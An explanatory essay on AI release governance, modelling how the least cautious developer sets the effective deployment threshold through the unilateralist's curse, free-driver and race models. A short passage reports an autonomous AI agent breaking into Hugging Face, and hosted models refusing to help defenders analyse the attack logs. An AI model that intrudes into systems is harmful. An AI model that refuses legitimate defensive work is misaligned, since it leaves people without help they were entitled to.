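# How the least cautious AI developer sets the effective deployment threshold

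## What it means for one developer's bar to decide for everyone

Companies that build advanced AI models mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release, and several of them can now build models with similar abilities. If one of those abilities is dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, the public gets it as soon as any one company releases a model that has it. Other companies may have looked at the same risk and held back, but that keeps the ability from the public only until the least cautious company is ready, so in practice that company's standard applies to everyone.

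Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a version of this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. If one developer paused to build protections while others carried on without them, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet. Anthropic's point is about the direction of the whole industry. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes the narrower point that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to publish. This version is easier to state exactly, but it needs a few definitions.

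### Bars, thresholds and kinds of release

A developer's *bar* is how much evidence of safety it requires before it releases a system. A developer with a lower bar accepts more risk. The *effective threshold* is the bar that determines whether a capability becomes available to the world.

Two systems are *comparable* if one can stand in for the other for the specific capability in question. A high overall ranking is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical treatment of release decisions, calls nearly the same idea an "adequate substitute". Commey notes that a model might replace another for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion on its own.

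A model's *weights* (or parameters) are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. When a developer publishes *open weights*, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it. With *hosted access*, the weights stay on the developer's machines and users send requests to the model, so the developer can monitor use, restrict it or withdraw the service. A developer can also combine the two in a *staged release*, giving the model to selected users first and to the public later. The Chinese company Z.AI did this with its model GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners for testing, then to more users through hosted access, and finally to the public as open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary on this spectrum of access at the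 point where the weights become public.

A model that meets a developer's bar as a hosted service can fail to meet it as a download. Hosted models come with refusals, filters and monitoring, but a skilled user can remove an open model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore advise developers to judge an open model by the most a well-resourced user could get it to do, and a hosted model by how it behaves as deployed.

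An incident from July 2026 shows, from the defender's side, how the form of access can prevent one model from substituting for another, whatever their benchmark scores. An autonomous AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and the company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The hosted commercial models it tried first refused, apparently because the material looked like an attack. The team finished the job with an open model, GLM 5.2, running on its own machines.

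### Three developers and one system

Suppose three developers can build comparable systems. The first will release a system if the chance of serious harm is at most 1%, the second accepts up to 3%, and the third, which has the lowest bar, accepts up to 10%. Testing puts the chance of serious harm from the new system at 5%, and all three developers believe that figure. The first two hold back, but the third releases the system. The capability is now available, so the effective threshold was 10%.

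None of the three developers in this story has made a mistake or acted recklessly by their own standards. They agree on the facts and differ only in how much risk they will accept. Tse and colleagues expect real developers to differ in this way too.

On these assumptions, only the least cautious developer's bar affects the outcome. If the 1% developer tightens its bar to 0.1%, nothing changes. If the 10% developer tightens its bar to 4%, no one releases the system. A fourth developer could loosen the effective threshold or leave it unchanged, but could not tighten it.

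If the 10% developer is six months behind, only the two stricter developers have the system for those six months, and neither will release it. The effective threshold during that time is 3%, because the 3% developer would still release a system with a 2% chance of harm. The threshold loosens to 10% when the 10% developer catches up.

| Chance of serious harm | First six months | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
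| 0.5% | All who have it release | All release |
| 2% | The 3% developer releases | The 3% and 10% developers release |
| 5% | Nobody releases | The 10% developer releases |
| 12% | Nobody releases | Nobody releases |

If developer *i* accepts a risk of up to *tᵢ* and can build the system by date *aᵢ*, then the effective threshold on date *d* is the largest *tᵢ* among the developers with *aᵢ* ≤ *d*. A six-month delay is realistic in at least one field. According to Commey, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that, on cybersecurity tasks, leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier.

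The percentages are a simplification. Developers seldom put a number on the risk they will accept, and their policies mostly describe capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. Developers also don't always fall in a single order from strict to lax. A company might be careful about biology but relaxed about hacking, so different companies could set the effective threshold for different capabilities.

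### When the claim holds

The 10% developer's bar governs only under certain conditions, and the example quietly assumed all of them.

The 10% developer's bar decides for everyone only if its system can substitute for the ones the others are holding back. If the system is noticeably worse at the dangerous task, its release makes less capability available than the others are withholding. The people one is worried about must also be able to use it, which is why *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access. The paper estimated that running Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least eight high-end chips, costing about $200,000. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 such chips for Kimi K3, an open model it published in July 2026. Hardware requirements like these stop a lone amateur but probably not a government.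 They are also less of a barrier than they seem, because users can rent hardware and because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and republish the result for ordinary users to run.

One developer's bar decides for everyone only if a single release is enough to cause the harm. This is true of only some harms, and it is the condition people most easily overlook.

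No one can veto a model's release worldwide. A regulator might be able to block a release within its own country, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of open weights as spreading internationally once a developer has released them. No government's authority extends that far. American export controls on chips, Commey's example, may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

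Finally, the release has to be irreversible. A developer can open a closed model at any time but can't reverse that decision. Removing the model from download sites will put off casual users, but copies will survive elsewhere. If the 10% developer instead offers only hosted access, it can shut the service when harm appears, which returns the effective threshold to 3%. Thinking Machines, a company that publishes open models of its own, gives this as a reason for releasing models in stages. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out that a provider who lets customers fine-tune a model on the provider's machines can still monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. Withdrawing access prevents further use but does nothing about a weapon design that someone has already obtained.

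Where the conditions hold, the problem may be worse than the argument implies, because deliberate release is only one way a capability can become available. Commey also counts theft, leaks, access bought through intermediaries, and distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. A given user gets the capability as soon as any of these routes succeeds. If the routes are independent and each has a constant chance of succeeding per month, their rates add up, so two routes that would each take two years on average will together take one. Somebody might therefore get the capability even if all three developers in the example held back.

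The date a capability becomes available will also differ from user to user. A state agency can steal weights or train its own model, so it may have a substitute long before any public release, while an amateur usually has to wait until a model can be downloaded. "Available to the world" here means available to people without special means, who are the group a cautious developer has the best chance of delaying.

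### Harms from availability and harms from each deployment

Some harms depend on whether a capability is available at all. If a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the danger comes from whoever goes looking for such a model, and one downloadable copy is as useful to that person as five. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a post on an online forum, roughly estimates that releasing the weights of models that give amateurs significant help of this kind would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of that figure, which the author calls quite uncertain, comes from a small added chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. The estimate is relative to a world in which nobody releases such a model openly and the closed models have good safeguards. It therefore measures the harm of going from no open model to some, and tells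 us little about the harm of one more release after that, which could be close to zero.

Other harms grow with each deployment. Suppose each of the three developers has a medical model that recommends a dangerous dose once in every 10,000 consultations, and its hospital customers would use the model for 100,000 consultations a month. If all three release, hospitals get about 30 dangerous recommendations a month. If only the 10% developer releases, they get about 10. The two cautious developers protect their own customers whatever the 10% developer decides.

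Customers can undo this protection, however. If all the hospitals that the cautious developers turned away buy from the 10% developer, the total returns to 30. The amount of protection left depends on how many customers wait instead of switching, and a hospital might well wait if it knows why its supplier is holding back.

Open weights also make this second kind of harm harder to repair. A host can correct a fault for every user at once, but Tse and colleagues observe that a correction to an open model reaches only those who choose to install it, and that a flaw in a popular model carries over into the products built on it. They add that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the user means no harm and the training data look benign. A cautious developer's customers avoid these problems as long as neither they nor the companies they rely on build on such a model.

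Many harms fall between the two. In fraud, for example, one available model is enough for a determined gang, but the total damage also depends on how many people find it easy to try. Commey models these opportunists separately from well-resourced attackers because cheap public access mainly changes the number of opportunists. For harms like these, a cautious developer still does some good after a rival has released a model, though less than before.

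### Three causes of a low effective threshold

One reason the lowest bar is so low is error. When each developer can act alone, the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release. This is called the unilateralist's curse. Another reason is competition, because a developer bears the burden of its own caution while everyone shares the benefit. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) therefore expect markets to supply too little safety. Publishing weights is also irreversible, even if the developer later adopts a stricter bar.

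These causes call for different remedies. Pooling test results could correct an honest misjudgement, but it would not help a company that already knows the risk and fears losing its customers. Once people have downloaded a model, neither better evidence nor an agreement between rivals will undo its release.

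## The unilateralist's curse: how honest errors favour release (2012–2016)

Developers who all apply the same standard and care only about the public good can still, as a group, release dangerous systems too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, which expanded on a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013). In the 2016 paper's opening example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help someone build a weapon, or help others defend against one. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The details soon become widely known.

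That scientist need not be vain or reckless. Everyone in the group wants what is best for the world, but they judge the same question differently. The person who acts is the one who judges acting most favourably, and the most favourable of several judgements is likely to be too favourable.

Bostrom and colleagues took their examples from weapons, biology, geoengineering and journalism, not AI, and their paper appeared three years before OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2. Their closest parallel to publishing a model's weights is the publication of how the hydrogen bomb worked. By their account, probably only four governments knew this until the late 1970s, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication would. Bostrom and colleagues think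 it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong. They are more willing to fault Thomas Austin, who did what many others could have done but hadn't when he brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm.

### The model

Suppose several developers have comparable systems, and each asks whether releasing its system would do the world more good than harm. Let *V* be the true net benefit of release. Each developer estimates *V* with some error and releases its system if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and average zero, so a developer is as likely to underestimate *V* as to overestimate it.

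Take a system with *V* = −1, measured in units in which the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A developer will release this harmful system only if its error is greater than +1. If errors follow the normal bell curve, this happens with probability *p* = 0.16. The developer correctly holds back the other 84% of the time. For the system to stay unreleased, every developer has to hold back, and because their errors are independent, the chance that all *n* of them do so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore

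1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For five developers this is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%.

| Developers | Chance that at least one releases the harmful system | Average error of the most optimistic developer | Estimate each must demand to bring the group back to 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | +0.56 | +0.39 |
| 5 | 58% | +1.16 | +0.83 |
| 10 | 82% | +1.54 | +1.12 |

As the group grows, each developer still makes the mistake 16% of the time, but there are more chances for someone to make it. Bostrom and colleagues prove that the group's chance of error approaches 100% as more agents join, unless no error can be large enough to make the act look good.

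The problem is worse when the errors are large compared with the harm. If the true value is −2 instead of −1, at least one of five developers releases the system only 11% of the time, and at −3 less than 1% of the time. The curse is therefore mostly a problem for releases whose harm is hard to see in advance. The 58% figure is not a forecast for any real model.

The model leaves out self-interest, including the pressure of a race, and a general tendency towards optimism, which would lead even a single developer to release too often. Either could add to the excess releases caused by the curse.

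Economists had already found the same pattern in auctions, where they call it the *winner's curse*. When several companies bid for an oil field of unknown value, the company with the highest estimate wins. That estimate is usually too high, so the winner tends to overpay. As the third column of the table shows, the most optimistic of five developers overestimates the value of release by 1.16 on average, which is enough to make a system worth −1 look slightly beneficial.

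The average of many independent estimates gets closer to the truth as the group grows, a result related to Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem on majority votes. But when anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate rather than the average.

### Raising the bar to compensate

An experienced bidder deals with the winner's curse by bidding less than its own estimate, and a developer can similarly raise its bar for release. For five developers to be no more likely than one to release the harmful system, the probability that all five hold back must be 84%. Each must then hold back with probability 0.84 to the power of one fifth, or 96.6%. That requires a bar 1.83 above the true value of −1, so each developer should release only if its estimate is above +0.83.

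The higher bar would be hard for a developer to accept. The developer would have to hold back a system that its own tests suggest is good for the world, merely because four other companies could also release it. But the group loses very little. If the system is beneficial, with *V* = +1, at least one of the five will still release it about 99% of the time, compared with 84% for a single developer with its bar at zero.

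The benefit of a higher bar depends on how many developers adopt it. If four of the five raise their bar to +0.83 and the last leaves its bar at zero, the chance of a harmful release is 27%. If only one raises its bar, the chance falls from 58% to 52%. That reduction is small, but in the earlier example, where the developers agreed about the risk and one would accept 10%, extra caution from the strictest developer had no effect. When the problem is error, any of the five might misjudge, so extra caution by any of them helps a little.

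### Remedies for developers with secrets

Bostrom and colleagues turn this reasoning into the *principle of conformity*. It applies when people are acting for the common good and any one of them could go ahead alone. Each should become less willing to do so, to the point where the group would no longer be expected to act too often if everyone did the same. The principle doesn't specify how to do this. The paper considers several methods, and its model can be used to compare them for five developers.

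| How the five developers decide | Chance of releasing a harmful system (−1) | Chance of releasing a beneficial system (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each releases if its own estimate is above 0 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Each releases if its own estimate is above 0.83 | 16% | 99% |
| One named developer decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| They release only if all five agree | 0.01% | 42% |

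On these numbers, sharing information is the best remedy, but it is also the one that commercial secrecy most obstructs. A developer's safety test results can reveal how capable its next model is and how it was trained. Some results are also dangerous in themselves, such as a transcript in which a model gives working advice on a pathogen. Bostrom and colleagues note that disclosing information may itself be the act in dispute.

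However, averaging requires little disclosure. In the model, each developer reports only its estimate, and a trusted third party could collect these numbers without passing on the tests behind them. Honesty is a harder problem, because a company that wants to slow a rival down has a reason to report more danger than it sees. The third party also has to know which developers to ask, and it may not have heard of a small company or a foreign laboratory with a comparable system. Bostrom and colleagues expect some disagreements to persist even after people have shared everything they can.

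A developer can also correct for the curse without consulting the others, by asking what it would conclude if its decision determined whether such a system was released. Its decision makes little difference if another developer will release a comparable system anyway, so it should assume that all the others have held back, and ask why. If they held back because their tests were unfavourable, that is evidence against its own favourable result. Suppose three developers each have a test that is right 75% of the time, and a system is as likely to be harmful as beneficial. If one test is favourable and the other two are unfavourable, the chance that the system is beneficial is only 25%.

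Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best bar for developers who all reason like this and whose systems vary in true value around zero, with the same spread as the errors. It is +0.54 for two developers and +1 for four. These bars are higher than those in the first table because they are set to give the best average result over many systems, good and bad, whereas the earlier ones only bring the error rate for one harmful system back to 16%. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong showed in a 2012 technical report that if everyone follows the best shared rule of this kind, no one can improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

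This reasoning undermines itself if every developer holds back whatever its own test shows, on the grounds that the others' silence must mean danger. All of them are then silent regardless of what they saw, so their silence is no evidence of danger. Each would be right to go back to trusting its own test, which starts the circle again. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on an online forum, applies earlier work on jury voting to resolve this. In one of its examples, 15 agents whose impressions are right 75% of the time decide whether to publish a paper. The solution is for an agent with a favourable impression to publish only about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acted on their impression and about 2% under a majority vote.

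Companies are unlikely to decide releases by lottery, but when they estimate how beneficial a release would be, they can get the same effect by requiring a higher estimate before releasing. A bigger, practical difficulty is that a developer usually doesn't know why its rivals are silent. They may have found a danger, but they may also be unable to build the system or be planning to release it next month. Their silence is a reason for caution only if they found a danger. A developer that withholds a system for safety reasons can therefore help by announcing this, even without publishing its tests, because a less cautious rival would then at least have some evidence to weigh.

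It is unclear whether companies would reason this well. The forum post cites a 2003 study of federal auctions in which bidding firms handled the winner's curse impressively. That is encouraging, but a bidder finds out fairly soon whether an oil field was worth the price. A developer makes few comparable decisions and may never learn how close it came to causing a disaster.

The remaining remedy is to leave the decision to someone else. Each developer may believe what it likes about the system, as long as it doesn't act on that belief alone. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They point out that even an arbitrary rule would work, such as letting the tallest person decide, because then only one person's error matters. A majority vote is better, since a single wild estimate counts as only one vote. As a real case of restraint, they cite the 1974 agreement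 among American microbiologists to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

Voting requires developers to disclose less than pooling evidence does, because each only has to say yes or no. But a developer must still reveal that it has a comparable system, which may be its most valuable secret. If only developers with the system take part, the vote leaves out any company that thought the capability too dangerous to build, and so is biased towards release. A developer might also want to vote while intending to ignore the result. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding such a developer, but it could still release the system. Deferring to national law creates a similar problem among countries, because the country that judges a release most favourably will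 allow it.

### Shared errors, good releases and vetoes

The calculation so far assumes that the developers' errors are independent. But real developers have read the same research, and they may use the same public tests and hire the same outside evaluators. If all five made exactly the same error, they would behave like one developer, and the chance of a harmful release would be 16%. If their errors had a correlation of one half, the chance would be about 41%. So the curse weakens as errors become more alike, though fairly slowly.

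When shared errors do lead to a harmful release, all five developers release together, and a vote or an average can't help because everyone is wrong in the same direction. A comment on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, another forum post, gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru. Their agreement looks like a large majority but reflects only one person's judgment. The same would be true of five companies that all relied on one evaluator's report.

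The main objection in that post is that people who act alone have often been right. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted hand-washing against the opinion of his profession, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. The model allows for this. Because any one developer can release a system, harmful releases are likely, but a beneficial system, with *V* = +1, stays unreleased only if all five developers wrongly hold back, which happens about once in 10,000 times.

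Bostrom and colleagues accept that history seems to count against their principle. They reply that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones. They also suggest that past societies were so deferential that the curse may have done some good by countering excessive conformity. If societies are still too conformist, removing the curse could make matters worse.

There seems to be little of that pressure in the release of AI models. Developers earn money and prestige by releasing, so their incentives mostly push the same way as the curse. Wrongly publishing the weights of a harmful system is also irreversible, whereas wrongly withholding a beneficial one deprives people of its benefits only until the developer changes its mind or someone else releases a comparable system. That delay can still hurt people, such as a patient who needed the system this year, so a developer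 that applied a higher bar to every release, including those that pose no serious danger, would do real harm for little gain.

The bias reverses when each member of a group can block an act instead of performing it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Suppose five bodies must all approve a beneficial system, and each mistakenly judges it harmful 16% of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, at least one will block it 58% of the time.

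Which mistake is worse depends on the stakes. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) provided a way to decide by comparing an organisation in which either of two people can approve a project with one in which both must. If each person approves a given kind of project with probability *p*, the first organisation approves it with probability *p*(2 − *p*) and the second with probability *p*². The two differ only when the reviewers disagree, so one approval should be enough if the projects they disagree on are, on average, worth doing. Otherwise, both should have to approve. One approval may well be enough for a new chatbot feature, but disagreement between competent reviewers is a good reason to delay a system that might help someone make a biological weapon.

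Real developers fall between these extremes. Inside a company several people may be able to stop a release, while across the industry one company's approval is enough. Sah and Stiglitz also studied this arrangement, and thought it loosely resembled a market economy. Suppose that in each of five companies three independent reviewers must all approve a release, and that each judges wrongly 16% of the time. Then the chance that any company releases a harmful system is only 2%, and the chance that at least one releases a beneficial system is 99%. In theory this comes close to the result of pooling all the estimates, and no company has to share its secrets. But it depends heavily on the reviewers being independent. Three reviewers who read the same test report and answer to the same chief executive might make the same mistakes, so requiring all three to approve would add much less protection.

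Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but doubted that it matters in most of life, because institutions already catch many of the errors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually send it on for development even if it might have side effects, since later stages exist to find them. Armstrong thought the curse was most serious where such checks are missing, namely with small chances of extreme harm, in poorly regulated fields and with new technologies. He wrote that future AI would combine all three. Extreme harms are also hard to estimate because there is little data, so opinions about them will vary widely, and in the model wider errors make the curse stronger.

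Staged release provides some of the later checks Armstrong had in mind, because a developer can still stop if its first estimate proves too optimistic.

### Free drivers and weakest links

The developers in these cases wanted the same thing but made mistakes, whereas the three in the earlier example made none and differed only in how much risk they would accept. In both situations, an outsider would see one developer go ahead while the others held back. Showing that developer the others' evidence would help distinguish the two, because the developer should change its mind only if it had misjudged the risk.

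Weitzman (2015) described the second case in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, using geoengineering as the example. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet for perhaps eight billion dollars a year, cheap enough for a medium-sized country to do alone. In Weitzman's model, countries want different amounts of cooling, and none of them is mistaken about anything. If each is free to add particles and none can remove another's, the world gets the amount preferred by whichever country wants the most. Weitzman calls that country the *free driver*, in contrast to the free rider, who leaves others to pay for something everyone wants. Likewise, the effective deployment threshold for an AI system is the largest risk that any developer with the system will accept.

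Weitzman proposes a lopsided vote as the remedy. If too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, a proposal to increase it should need three quarters of the votes, and a proposal to reduce it only one quarter. If five equally populous countries want levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the free driver would impose 10 on everyone. Under his rule the level settles at 2, because only three of the five countries would vote to raise it to 3 and only one would vote to lower it to 1. In his model, this level also does the least total harm.

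Half of this remedy is useless for open weights. The assembly can reduce the cooling because the particles don't last. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991 and cooled the Earth by about half a degree, temperatures returned to normal within a couple of years. A vote to reduce the availability of a published model would have no effect, since *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that there is no "undo" function. That leaves the vote to release, which has to take place before the model is published and bind the developer that most wants to go ahead. Weitzman calls his proposal almost surely naive, given how rarely countries let an international vote bind them.

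An older idea from economics has the same structure. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some public goods depend on the smallest contribution, as a chain depends on its weakest link. Keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation can be seen as such a good, with the least cautious developer as the weakest link.

The two ideas lead to different expectations, however. Hirshleifer found that the usual shortage of public goods tends to be much milder in weakest-link cases. If everyone else has done their part, a person who shirks loses the benefit too, and so has a strong reason to match the others. But this works only if the weakest contributor wants the good. The 10% developer doesn't want the system withheld, because it has judged the risk acceptable and decided that the world, or at least the company, is better off with the system released.

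The free driver is therefore the better description of model release when developers differ in the risk they will accept. It also fits because publishing a model costs very little once someone has paid to train it, although the high cost of training greatly limits the number of possible drivers. The weakest link describes developers who would all prefer to hold back but who release because each expects another to do so first. A believable promise from the others might be enough to stop them, whereas the 10% developer would have to give up something it wants in order to hold back.

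## Race models: why developers lower their own bars (2013–2025)

Developers can judge a risk correctly, agree that it is too high, and still take it. A company that waits for better safeguards may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Each company lowers its bar because it expects the others to lower theirs, even though every company would prefer all of them to be careful. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which a developer makes an honest mistake about the risk, and from the free-driver problem, in which a developer is content with it.

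### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's safety then affects the outcome. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts everyone equally. A team's safety level therefore corresponds to its deployment bar, and the winner's bar is the effective threshold.

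Winning with an AI that works is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call *enmity*, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In a simple example, two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0 and an enmity of 0.5, and each knows the other's capability. If both chose full safety, the stronger team would win without a disaster and get a payoff of 1, while the weaker team would get 0.5. But if the weaker team cuts its safety to just under 0.8, it wins narrowly and has an almost 80% chance of getting 1, which is better than a certain 0.5. The stronger team then has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, which gives the weaker team a reason to cut further.

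| Stronger team's safety | Safety below which the weaker team overtakes | Weaker team's payoff if it overtakes | Weaker team's payoff if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Once the stronger team has lowered its safety level to 0.4, the weaker team gains nothing by overtaking. The race settles at this Nash equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The stronger team wins and the weaker team never builds anything, but the chance of disaster is 60%. The whole risk comes from the weaker team being so close behind. The expected payoffs are 0.4 for the stronger team and 0.2 for the weaker, compared with 1 and 0.5 under full safety.

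The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.5 keeps full safety, but with a lead of 0.05 it keeps a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

### Enmity, numbers and information

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. Armstrong and colleagues derived the average chance of disaster for three states of knowledge, and their formulas give these results:

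| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, maximum 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous, and usually makes it safer. Adding teams usually makes it riskier, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race. For example, with a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

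Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing, even about themselves. In the first row of the table, two such teams each have an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by five percentage points, but it also adds ten points of disaster risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose by cutting safety. If two teams learn that they are nearly level, the leader has to give up most of its safety to stay ahead.

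Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers who can test each other's released models know much more.

The race model has a single winner, and the losers' systems never reach anyone. It therefore fits a race for one decisive invention better than it fits the market for AI models, where several companies sell similar products at once and any one of those products could cause the harm.

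### How one reckless developer pulls down the rest

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Vanderbilt University economist Polborn dropped the assumption of a single winner. In his model, every developer decides how tightly to restrict its product. Looser restrictions make the product stronger and earn the developer a larger share of a prize. But if any developer loosens its restrictions past an unknown limit, a catastrophe hits them all. The risk therefore depends only on the least restricted product.

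In Polborn's model, a developer that is stricter than its loosest rival gains nothing from being strict. The rival has already set the level of risk, so the stricter developer only gives up part of the prize, and it loosens its restrictions until they match the rival's. In equilibrium all developers are equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends on the developer with the strongest desire to win relative to its fear of the catastrophe. In the earlier example of three developers, the two that would accept risks of 1% and 3% kept their bars when the one that would accept 10% released. In this model, they would lower their bars to match.

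How far developers lower their bars depends on how much of the prize a small advantage wins. Suppose the whole prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and the risk rises in proportion to looseness. If a developer whose product is 10% stronger than its only rival's gets 57% of the prize, the chance of catastrophe in equilibrium is 6.7%. If the same advantage wins 95% of the prize, the chance is 42%. At 42%, each developer's expected loss is far larger than the whole prize, but neither can reduce the risk by itself. A lone developer would take no risk, because it would get the whole prize anyway.

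Polborn concludes that recklessness is a robust result whenever a technology could go catastrophically wrong and also gives its most reckless developer a large competitive advantage. However small the prize, a large enough advantage leads every developer to remove all its restrictions. These results assume that the developers settle on the safest equilibrium. Total recklessness is always an equilibrium too, since a developer surrounded by reckless rivals has nothing to gain from restraint. Polborn suggests that developers could avoid that worst case by moving one after another, with each seeing what the last had done.

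The result would be weaker in a market where a slightly better product wins only slightly more business. Polborn assumes that developers can make a model more dangerous at no cost, by lifting restrictions, but a more dangerous model may also be more expensive to train. If the extra cost is high enough, total recklessness is no longer inevitable, and developers that care less about winning may stay more cautious than the rest. Polborn also assumes that restrictions make a product less competitive, which is false if customers prefer the safer one.

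The model assumes that each developer suffers the full catastrophe. A company that escapes some of the harm it causes has even less reason to be careful than the model implies. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) simulated a race between three laboratories to separate this effect from the contest for the prize. Averaged over the two orders of removing these pressures, the contest for the prize accounted for 65% of the extra risk from racing when full speed carried a 75% chance of catastrophe, and for 44% when it carried a 25% chance. The rest came from each laboratory bearing only part of the danger it created. Gan presents the numbers as illustrative, but they suggest that making companies pay for the harm they cause would not stop a race by itself.

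The models differ on whether more competitors raise the risk. In Polborn's, risk is highest with two developers, because a small improvement is more likely to beat one rival than four. With five developers instead of two, his two chances of catastrophe fall from 6.7% to 4.5% and from 42% to 32%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, because in its model splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. Polborn worked on both papers, so the difference comes from the assumptions, and neither result seems a safe basis for deciding whether to allow a merger.

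In the second model, once there are enough companies, they keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the UChicago News article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This could be why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

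### When developers cooperate on safety

The main reply to these models is that the payoffs can change. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, treat safety as a collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off if everyone were careful but each is tempted not to be. They ask what would have to change for caution to become the sensible choice for a single company.

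Suppose two companies each get 4 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by being careless whatever the other does, so both are careless and get 1 each. Suppose instead that some customers leave a company that is careless when its rival is careful, so that it gets 3 rather than 5. A company should then be careful if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will be. If a careful company with a careless rival also gets 0.5 rather than 0, the chance only has to be more than one in three.

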